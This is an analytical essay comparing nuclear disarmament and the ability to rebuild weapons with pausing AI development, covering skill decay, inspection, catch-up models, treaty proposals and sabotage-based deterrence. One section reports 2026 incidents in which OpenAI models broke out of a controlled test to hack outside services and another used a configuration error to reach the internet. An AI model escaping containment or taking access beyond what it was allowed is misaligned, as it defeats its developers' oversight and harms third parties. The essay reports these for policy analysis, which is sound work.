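Michael Mazarr, who advocated virtual arsenals, called long-term differences between states "a rather easy problem to solve". He argued that differences of a few hundred weapons would not enable any state to destroy its rival's forces in a first strike. Ford replied that a few hundred weapons could make a tremendous difference against some countries, and that an unexpected production problem could delay one state by months or years at the start of a race.

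Mazarr's argument is reasonable for two states that have both rebuilt large arsenals. If A has 700 weapons and B has 500, B can probably still retaliate. But the argument does not apply while B has none. In the example, if A made one weapon a month after its first, it would have about 50 by the time B finished one. A lead of that size would matter far less if both sides had hundreds.

He may have been less worried because his virtual arsenals consist mainly of stored parts. Reassembling a warhead takes less skill than making one from raw plutonium, so a state with stored parts would keep its ability to rebuild for longer. But many warheads use tritium, half of which decays about every 12 years, so without a fresh supply these warheads would eventually not work as designed.

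Forgetting also helps stability in another way, even when some countries forget more than others. Inexperienced staff would build less reliable weapons, and a government might hesitate to start a war with bombs that could fail. Suppose each of A's untested weapons has a 70 per cent chance of working, and a working weapon always destroys its target. If A aims one weapon at each of B's three rebuilding sites, it has only a 34 per cent chance of destroying them all. A could test a weapon first, but everyone would learn from the explosion what it was doing.

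### Weapons that beginners could build

A government that expected its experts to disappear could prepare a weapon that did not need them. An American specialist asked Ford whether the aim was to rebuild an F-22, an advanced stealth fighter, or just a biplane. Existing American warheads are closer to the F-22, because their designers wanted the largest explosion from the smallest package, so that one missile could carry several. They did not expect beginners to have to reproduce these warheads decades later.

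Weapons engineers have made parts easier to produce in the past. When Sandia took over production of neutron generators from a larger plant in the 1990s, its staff worked on a version better suited to their smaller factory. By the end of that decade, government advisers were calling for sturdier warheads that would be easier to manufacture. The administration of George W. Bush later proposed a Reliable Replacement Warhead with similar aims, but Congress stopped paying for it before anyone built one.

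Some evidence suggests that designing a simple weapon does not require inherited skill. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, which Livermore ran in the 1960s. The laboratory chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about weapons, gave them only unclassified information and asked for a credible design. In less than three years they produced one that experienced designers thought would work. But they did not have to make plutonium, machine it or assemble a device, and much of the tacit knowledge lies in those tasks. The experiment suggests that a state could replace its designers more easily than its production workers.

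The simplest kind of nuclear bomb fires one piece of uranium into another. The United States used one against Hiroshima without testing the design first, and South Africa chose the same kind of bomb. A state that kept enough highly enriched uranium could prepare to make such bombs with a fairly small staff, although they would be heavy and would use much more uranium than a modern weapon.

Simple designs would reduce the danger of one state losing expertise faster than the other, but they would also remove much of the extra warning. Suppose A and B each choose a weapon that takes 12 months to build at abolition, and that build time then grows by only 1 per cent a year for A and 2 per cent for B. After 20 years A needs about 15 months and B about 18. The gap is three months instead of 49, but a violator can finish in less than half the time the complicated weapon would take.

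Ford adds that states might have to develop these weapons, and perhaps test them, before they disarmed. He suggests that a government might plan to make a few easy-to-build weapons first and more advanced ones later. Other governments would struggle to believe that a country starting a new series of warheads was preparing to abolish them. A state with a long record of testing would also have more proven designs to choose from, so the countries that had tested least would gain least from an agreement to simplify weapons.

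### Inspectors who understand the weapons

Inspectors would need some of the knowledge that supporters of dismantlement want states to lose. David Lilienthal's board recognised this problem in 1946, so it wanted its proposed authority to do research on atomic explosives. The board called the subject "an essentially living art", and thought that only the best-informed agency would notice when a new discovery had made a previously harmless material or process dangerous.

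Iraq illustrates what inspectors lose when specialists retire. In 1991 inspectors there photographed large metal discs that puzzled many who saw the pictures. Veterans of the Manhattan Project helped identify them as parts for electromagnetic enrichment, a method the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned. If the photographs had been taken forty years later, there might have been nobody left with that experience.

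Governments also need weapons experts to disarm an illicit bomb or work out where it came from. LANL: The Rest of the Story (2008), a blog about Los Alamos, reposted a task force's finding that work against nuclear proliferation and terrorism needed experts from the weapons programme. A disarmed state would no longer have such a programme.

Recognising a weapons workshop takes fewer skills than running one. An inspector should know which machines and materials to look for, how a pit is made and which explanations are implausible. A country that wants to rebuild also needs practised machinists, chemists and assembly crews. An inspectorate of a few hundred people could therefore preserve a good deal of knowledge without being able to make many weapons, although its members would be very useful to any government that hired them.

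The inspectorate's hiring could reduce the danger of countries losing expertise unevenly, or make it worse. If it recruited from all the former nuclear powers in roughly equal numbers, each would have some citizens who still understood weapons. But if most of the experts came from one country because its laboratories had the best training, that country would have a hidden advantage.

### What civil industry would keep alive

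After abolition, weapons specialists would disappear faster than many of the tools they used. Aerospace companies and medical manufacturers would still make precise metal parts, and chemical firms would still handle dangerous materials. Their machines would keep improving, so a state that restarted its programme after 30 years might buy better equipment than its old plants had.

Computing has improved even faster. One modern data-centre processor can outperform ASCI Red, the supercomputer that Sandia installed in the 1990s to help simulate nuclear weapons, which was then the fastest in the world. But a simulation also requires a program that correctly describes how a weapon behaves. Gusterson found American scientists trying to convert old two-dimensional programs for new machines and to interpret test data that had sat in filing cabinets since the 1950s and 1960s. A state that had kept its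 programs and test records would gain much more from better computers than one that had destroyed them. A state could also hide a copy on a device small enough to fit in a pocket, so inspectors could never be sure that every state had destroyed its records and programs.

Civil industrial experience is a poorer substitute for experience with plutonium, which is toxic, can catch fire and changes its crystal structure as it heats and cools. A skilled turbine-blade machinist would still have to learn to work with it inside a sealed box. Better machines would reduce the skill needed, but someone would first have to work out how to set them up for a metal that civil factories rarely use.

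These advances would offset some of the decay, though nobody can say how much. Suppose they cut the rebuild times in the original example by 3 per cent a year while lost skills lengthened them at the same rates as before. After 20 years A would need about 17 months and B about 44. The gap would fall from 49 months to 27, but A would need only five months longer than it did when it disarmed.

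## What the arguments imply for pausing AI

Advances in civil technology would only partly make up for the skills a disarmed state lost, but during a pause on artificial intelligence they could more than make up for lost skills, because factories would keep producing better chips and engineers would keep using them. A country that paused AI development would still face much the same questions as a disarmed nuclear power: what it still had, how fast it could resume, whether a rival could resume sooner, and whether anyone would notice.

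In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas uses nuclear history to ask whether countries could hold AI back. By his count, governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon, and Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb was never built. Maas says his wider survey has about 160 candidate cases of restraint, many of which still need checking. He thinks people underestimate restraint because they remember the failures of arms control and forget the weapons that nobody built.

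Maas does not expect AI to be easy to stop. Some of the abandoned projects looked unworkable or too expensive, so they are poor guides to a technology that works and sells. Restraint was also easier when a project would take a long time to bring benefits, had no profitable uses along the way and belonged to a single institution. AI mostly lacks these features. Governments also dropped most of these projects before producing anything that worked, which is easier than giving up a finished weapon, as South Africa did.

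Writers on AI have drawn on arms control and Cold War deterrence, but few seem to have taken up Schell's idea that the ability to rebuild could itself deter. Maas does not discuss it. The comparisons with nuclear rearmament below are inferences from the nuclear debate, except where they are attributed to a named author.

### What would remain

"Pausing AI" can mean several things. A company can stop training new models while customers keep using the old ones, which resembles a ban on making new warheads. It can withdraw a model from use, which resembles taking missiles off duty and storing their warheads. Governments can also try to remove a capability from the world, so that no system anywhere can, for example, break into well-defended computer networks, and only this resembles abolishing nuclear weapons.

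A model's weights are the numbers that its developers adjust during training, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a one-terabyte drive. A company that withdraws a model normally keeps its weights, so it can put the model back into service almost at once. To remove the capability, governments would have to delete every copy, including any stolen ones, and stop anyone from training a replacement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical future in which governments delete every copy of one dangerous system but still conclude that AI development is heading for catastrophe.

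Deleting a model is hopeless once its developer has published the weights. Chinese companies have released many of the strongest models with published weights. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). His figure covers Chinese models in general, not only those with published weights, but it suggests that a capability that only one company has today could be available to download in about a year.

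A secret copy of a model resembles a hidden warhead because its owner has nothing left to build. But the owner needs chips to run the copy, and a great many to run it on a large scale. Inspectors who knew where the world's advanced chips were could therefore limit what a violator gained from the copy, which they could not do with a hidden warhead.

The chips would remain during a pause on training, and most would still be in use. Developers use the same chips to train models and to answer customers' requests, so a violator could switch some of them to training without building anything. A civil enrichment plant poses the same problem after disarmament, because it can be switched from making reactor fuel to making weapons material.

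Methods would also survive, and would probably improve. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. Its data ended in 2023, but if that rate held, a training run that needs 80,000 chips now would need 10,000 in two years. More efficient use of computing power still seems to matter a great deal. A researcher quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers it a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

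Skills should fade more slowly during an AI pause than in a disarmed weapons complex, because engineers barred from training the largest models could still train small ones, maintain existing ones and study their safety. Machinists barred from handling plutonium lose their skill through lack of practice. Countries that paused AI would therefore be less likely than disarmed nuclear powers to lose skills at different rates. They would be more likely to differ in how many chips they had.

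### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then let individual projects resume as it secured them.

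OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, said that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many projects involving Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Smaller training runs continued.

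On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was still training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, IT之家's report on a policy document the company published in November. The company barred internet access, used teams of AI agents to look for ways out, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. It has since built a "control room" that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

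OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) describes employees of OpenAI and Anthropic debating whether to stop training more advanced models. Neither company had announced that it would stop by late November.

Anthropic's pause postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel to a September essay calling for a slowdown. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would give Anthropic time to protect its weights against theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves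 as its developers intend.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller-scale research continued and that Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with security by January. The delay was still in force in early December.

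Outsiders can't check the delay directly. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day pretraining starts. There is some indirect evidence. In an October document for investors, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic had already said that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there could have brought legal penalties.

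These pauses provide little evidence of how long a developer would take to restart after losing its weights, chips or staff, because both companies kept all three. Both stopped on the understanding that they could start again, as the United States did when it gave up nuclear tests. OpenAI needed 11 days in September to repair its security, and could resume once it was satisfied.

### How soon a rival could catch up

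A treaty between governments would have to last for years and survive attempts to cheat. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) considers two countries that both stop improving their AI when one is six months ahead, and calculates what might happen if the country that is behind secretly restarts.

The follower improves through its own research and by learning from what the leader has already done. Gan assumes that this learning, which he calls diffusion, closes a fixed share *δ* of the gap each month. If the gap is *G* and the follower's own research closes an amount *a* each month, it catches up in

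*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

Diffusion slows as the gap narrows because there is less left to copy. In Gan's main example, diffusion provides about four-fifths of the follower's progress at first, and the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. The leader stays ahead if it discovers the restart and resumes its own work within those 12 months. Under an abolition treaty, other states must likewise discover a violator's restart and resume their own work in time to keep it from getting ahead.

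A disarmed state would usually need longer to rebuild as the years went by, but Gan finds the opposite for AI. He assumes that computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause, and that research capacity doubles every year.

Research capacity grows more slowly than the number of chips because extra chips bring diminishing returns. Even so, while the gap between the countries stays the same, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. An inspection system that took ten months to discover a restart would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

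Countries that are more alike have less time. If the follower had as many chips as the leader but learned nothing from the leader, it would make up the six months in 4.4 months at the start, 2.4 months after a year and 1.2 months after two years.

Gan also asks how much inspection the two countries would pay for. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it restarts and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. If inspectors make *m* findings a month on average and the other country has *w* months to respond, the chance of catching a restart in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Cheating stops being worthwhile when *mw* reaches ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, at which point the chance of being caught in time is 32 per cent.

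Compliance is worth 1.5 more than racing, and inspection lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, so neither will accept more than about 0.056 findings a month. The response time must therefore be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that in month 19, so the agreement is no longer worthwhile from then on. If inspection lowered payoffs by half as much, the agreement would last until almost month 32, and if it lowered them by twice as much, the agreement would never start.

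Gan chose these values for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. His test is also easy to meet. At 32 per cent, a government that restarted anyway would still succeed about two times in three, and few rivals would be comfortable with that.

The penalty for cheating in this model is that the other country resumes AI development too. This is very close to Schell's mechanism, although Gan does not present it that way. But if the AI might escape its makers' control, a threat to resume development is harder to believe than a threat to rebuild nuclear weapons, because the country carrying it out would endanger itself.

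In Gan's example above, restarting is worthwhile. When he instead uses the risks from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, and the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a violation. The threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. So deterrence by restarting is weakest when AI is most dangerous, which is when a pause would be most valuable.

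### Would a pause store up a jump?

A common objection to pausing is that chips and ideas would accumulate and cause a sudden leap when work resumed. In Gan's model, the leading country working at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, but only 3.6 months after a three-year pause.

Supporters of a pause reply that safety research would accumulate as well. In the same model, a three-year pause by both countries, with safety research continuing, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 2.3 per cent. This depends on the generous assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, a two-year pause still leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe.

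The model also cannot settle the objection. In the model, a fast climb is more dangerous than a slow climb through the same levels only because it leaves less time for safety research. People who worry about a jump usually fear that governments and companies would have no time to notice problems and adapt, which the model leaves out.

A treaty could reduce the jump by limiting chip production and some research, or by requiring countries to resume gradually under inspection. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they could not train larger models, a possibility Gan acknowledges but leaves out. But they would still want chips to serve customers.

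The problem is much smaller for short pauses. If computing power doubles every six months, it grows by about 17 per cent during a six-week delay like Anthropic's.

### What the proposals would do about a restart

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, proposes measures to keep restart time from shrinking. It would ban large training runs and restrict research that contributes to frontier AI, because better methods would let developers do more with the computing power they were still allowed. It cites earlier restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents. Countries would begin with transparency and confidence-building and work up to the full agreement, which would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically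 dangerous.

Gan's test case is the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. This five-year pause is much longer than the agreement lasts in any of Gan's main examples, so the plan would need cheaper inspection, faster responses or a limit on chips.

Amodei's proposal is much milder. He wants American law to require outside testing, independent evaluators working inside the companies, and risk assessments before a model is trained or used internally. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. OpenAI's leaders have suggested flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

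| Proposal | What would stop | Effect on a restart | Who would watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs and some research | Slows the improvement in methods that would speed it up | Inspectors, who would also check medium-sized training |
| Plan A | Frontier development from 2035 to 2040 | Gets faster if chips accumulate | Inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres |
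| Amodei's principles | Use of each new model to build the next, for 60 to 90 days | Adds weeks between generations | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside companies |

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He argues that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is far too short to allow this. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing.

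Their disagreement resembles the one over hedging in disarmament. Lifland is willing to stop first because he thinks the United States could start again, while Amodei thinks it might not be able to recover the lost time. Lifland's plan depends on discovering China's intentions before China can catch up. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi criticises Amodei for a different reason, arguing that Anthropic encourages other companies to race by racing itself.

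### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterring a dangerous bid for superintelligence without relying on a treaty. Under this scheme, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a country that seemed about to gain dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might use cyberattacks or, in an extreme case, bomb its data centres. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* likens the result to the mutual deterrence that followed the early pursuit of a nuclear monopoly.

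Schell wanted threatened states to respond to a violator by rearming themselves, whereas MAIM would have them sabotage the violator's AI project. The closest nuclear precedents for MAIM are the attacks on reactors and enrichment plants in Iraq, Syria and Iran. One advantage of sabotage over a treaty is speed, because a government can act without waiting for other governments to agree that a violation has occurred.

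IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that China would probably have time to notice and respond if AI took months or years to become superintelligent, but that an unexpected breakthrough in methods could surprise it. The paper also argues that even superintelligence probably couldn't easily overcome a nuclear arsenal, since a country can cut its command systems off from outside networks. If so, a nuclear-armed rival has less to fear from losing the AI race and less reason to risk an attack.

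Iran's enriched uranium apparently survived the bombing, which suggests another weakness in relying on attacks. An attack on a data centre would destroy chips that might take a long time to replace, but copies of the weights could survive elsewhere, as could the researchers' knowledge. A country that expected such attacks would want to bury or disperse its data centres, which would make them harder to inspect. Attacking American or Chinese data centres would also mean attacking a nuclear power, a risk that bombing Iran did not carry.

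### Warheads and models

Officials and experts often compare superintelligence with the atomic bomb, and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* examines how appropriate the comparison is. The comparison is most useful for thinking about verification. In both cases, an agreement can fail because of a hidden stock, a civil industry that can switch to forbidden work, or a response that comes too late.

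The nuclear comparison is less useful for deciding what to forbid. A bomb either exists or does not, and inspectors can weigh the material it needs, whereas AI improves by degrees and developers do not agree on how to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. thezvi objects that this covers only pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's models barely improved by that measure in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because most of the progress came from later stages of training, which a treaty limiting only perplexity would have missed.

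A pause in AI development would also have to withstand constant commercial pressure to restart, as well as the occasional international crisis. A disarmed state might leave its bomb factories closed for decades until a crisis gave it a reason to reopen them, but AI developers have a reason to resume every day, because better models earn money. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.3 trillion soon after it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

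Models can also help to build their successors, which a stored warhead cannot do. A country that stopped training but kept using its best models would still have much of the workforce it needed to resume training, and it could run more copies of them on any spare chips. Amodei's waiting period addresses this, but only for new models and for a few months. A longer pause would have to restrict what existing models could work on, which inspectors would find much harder to check than whether a large training run was under way.
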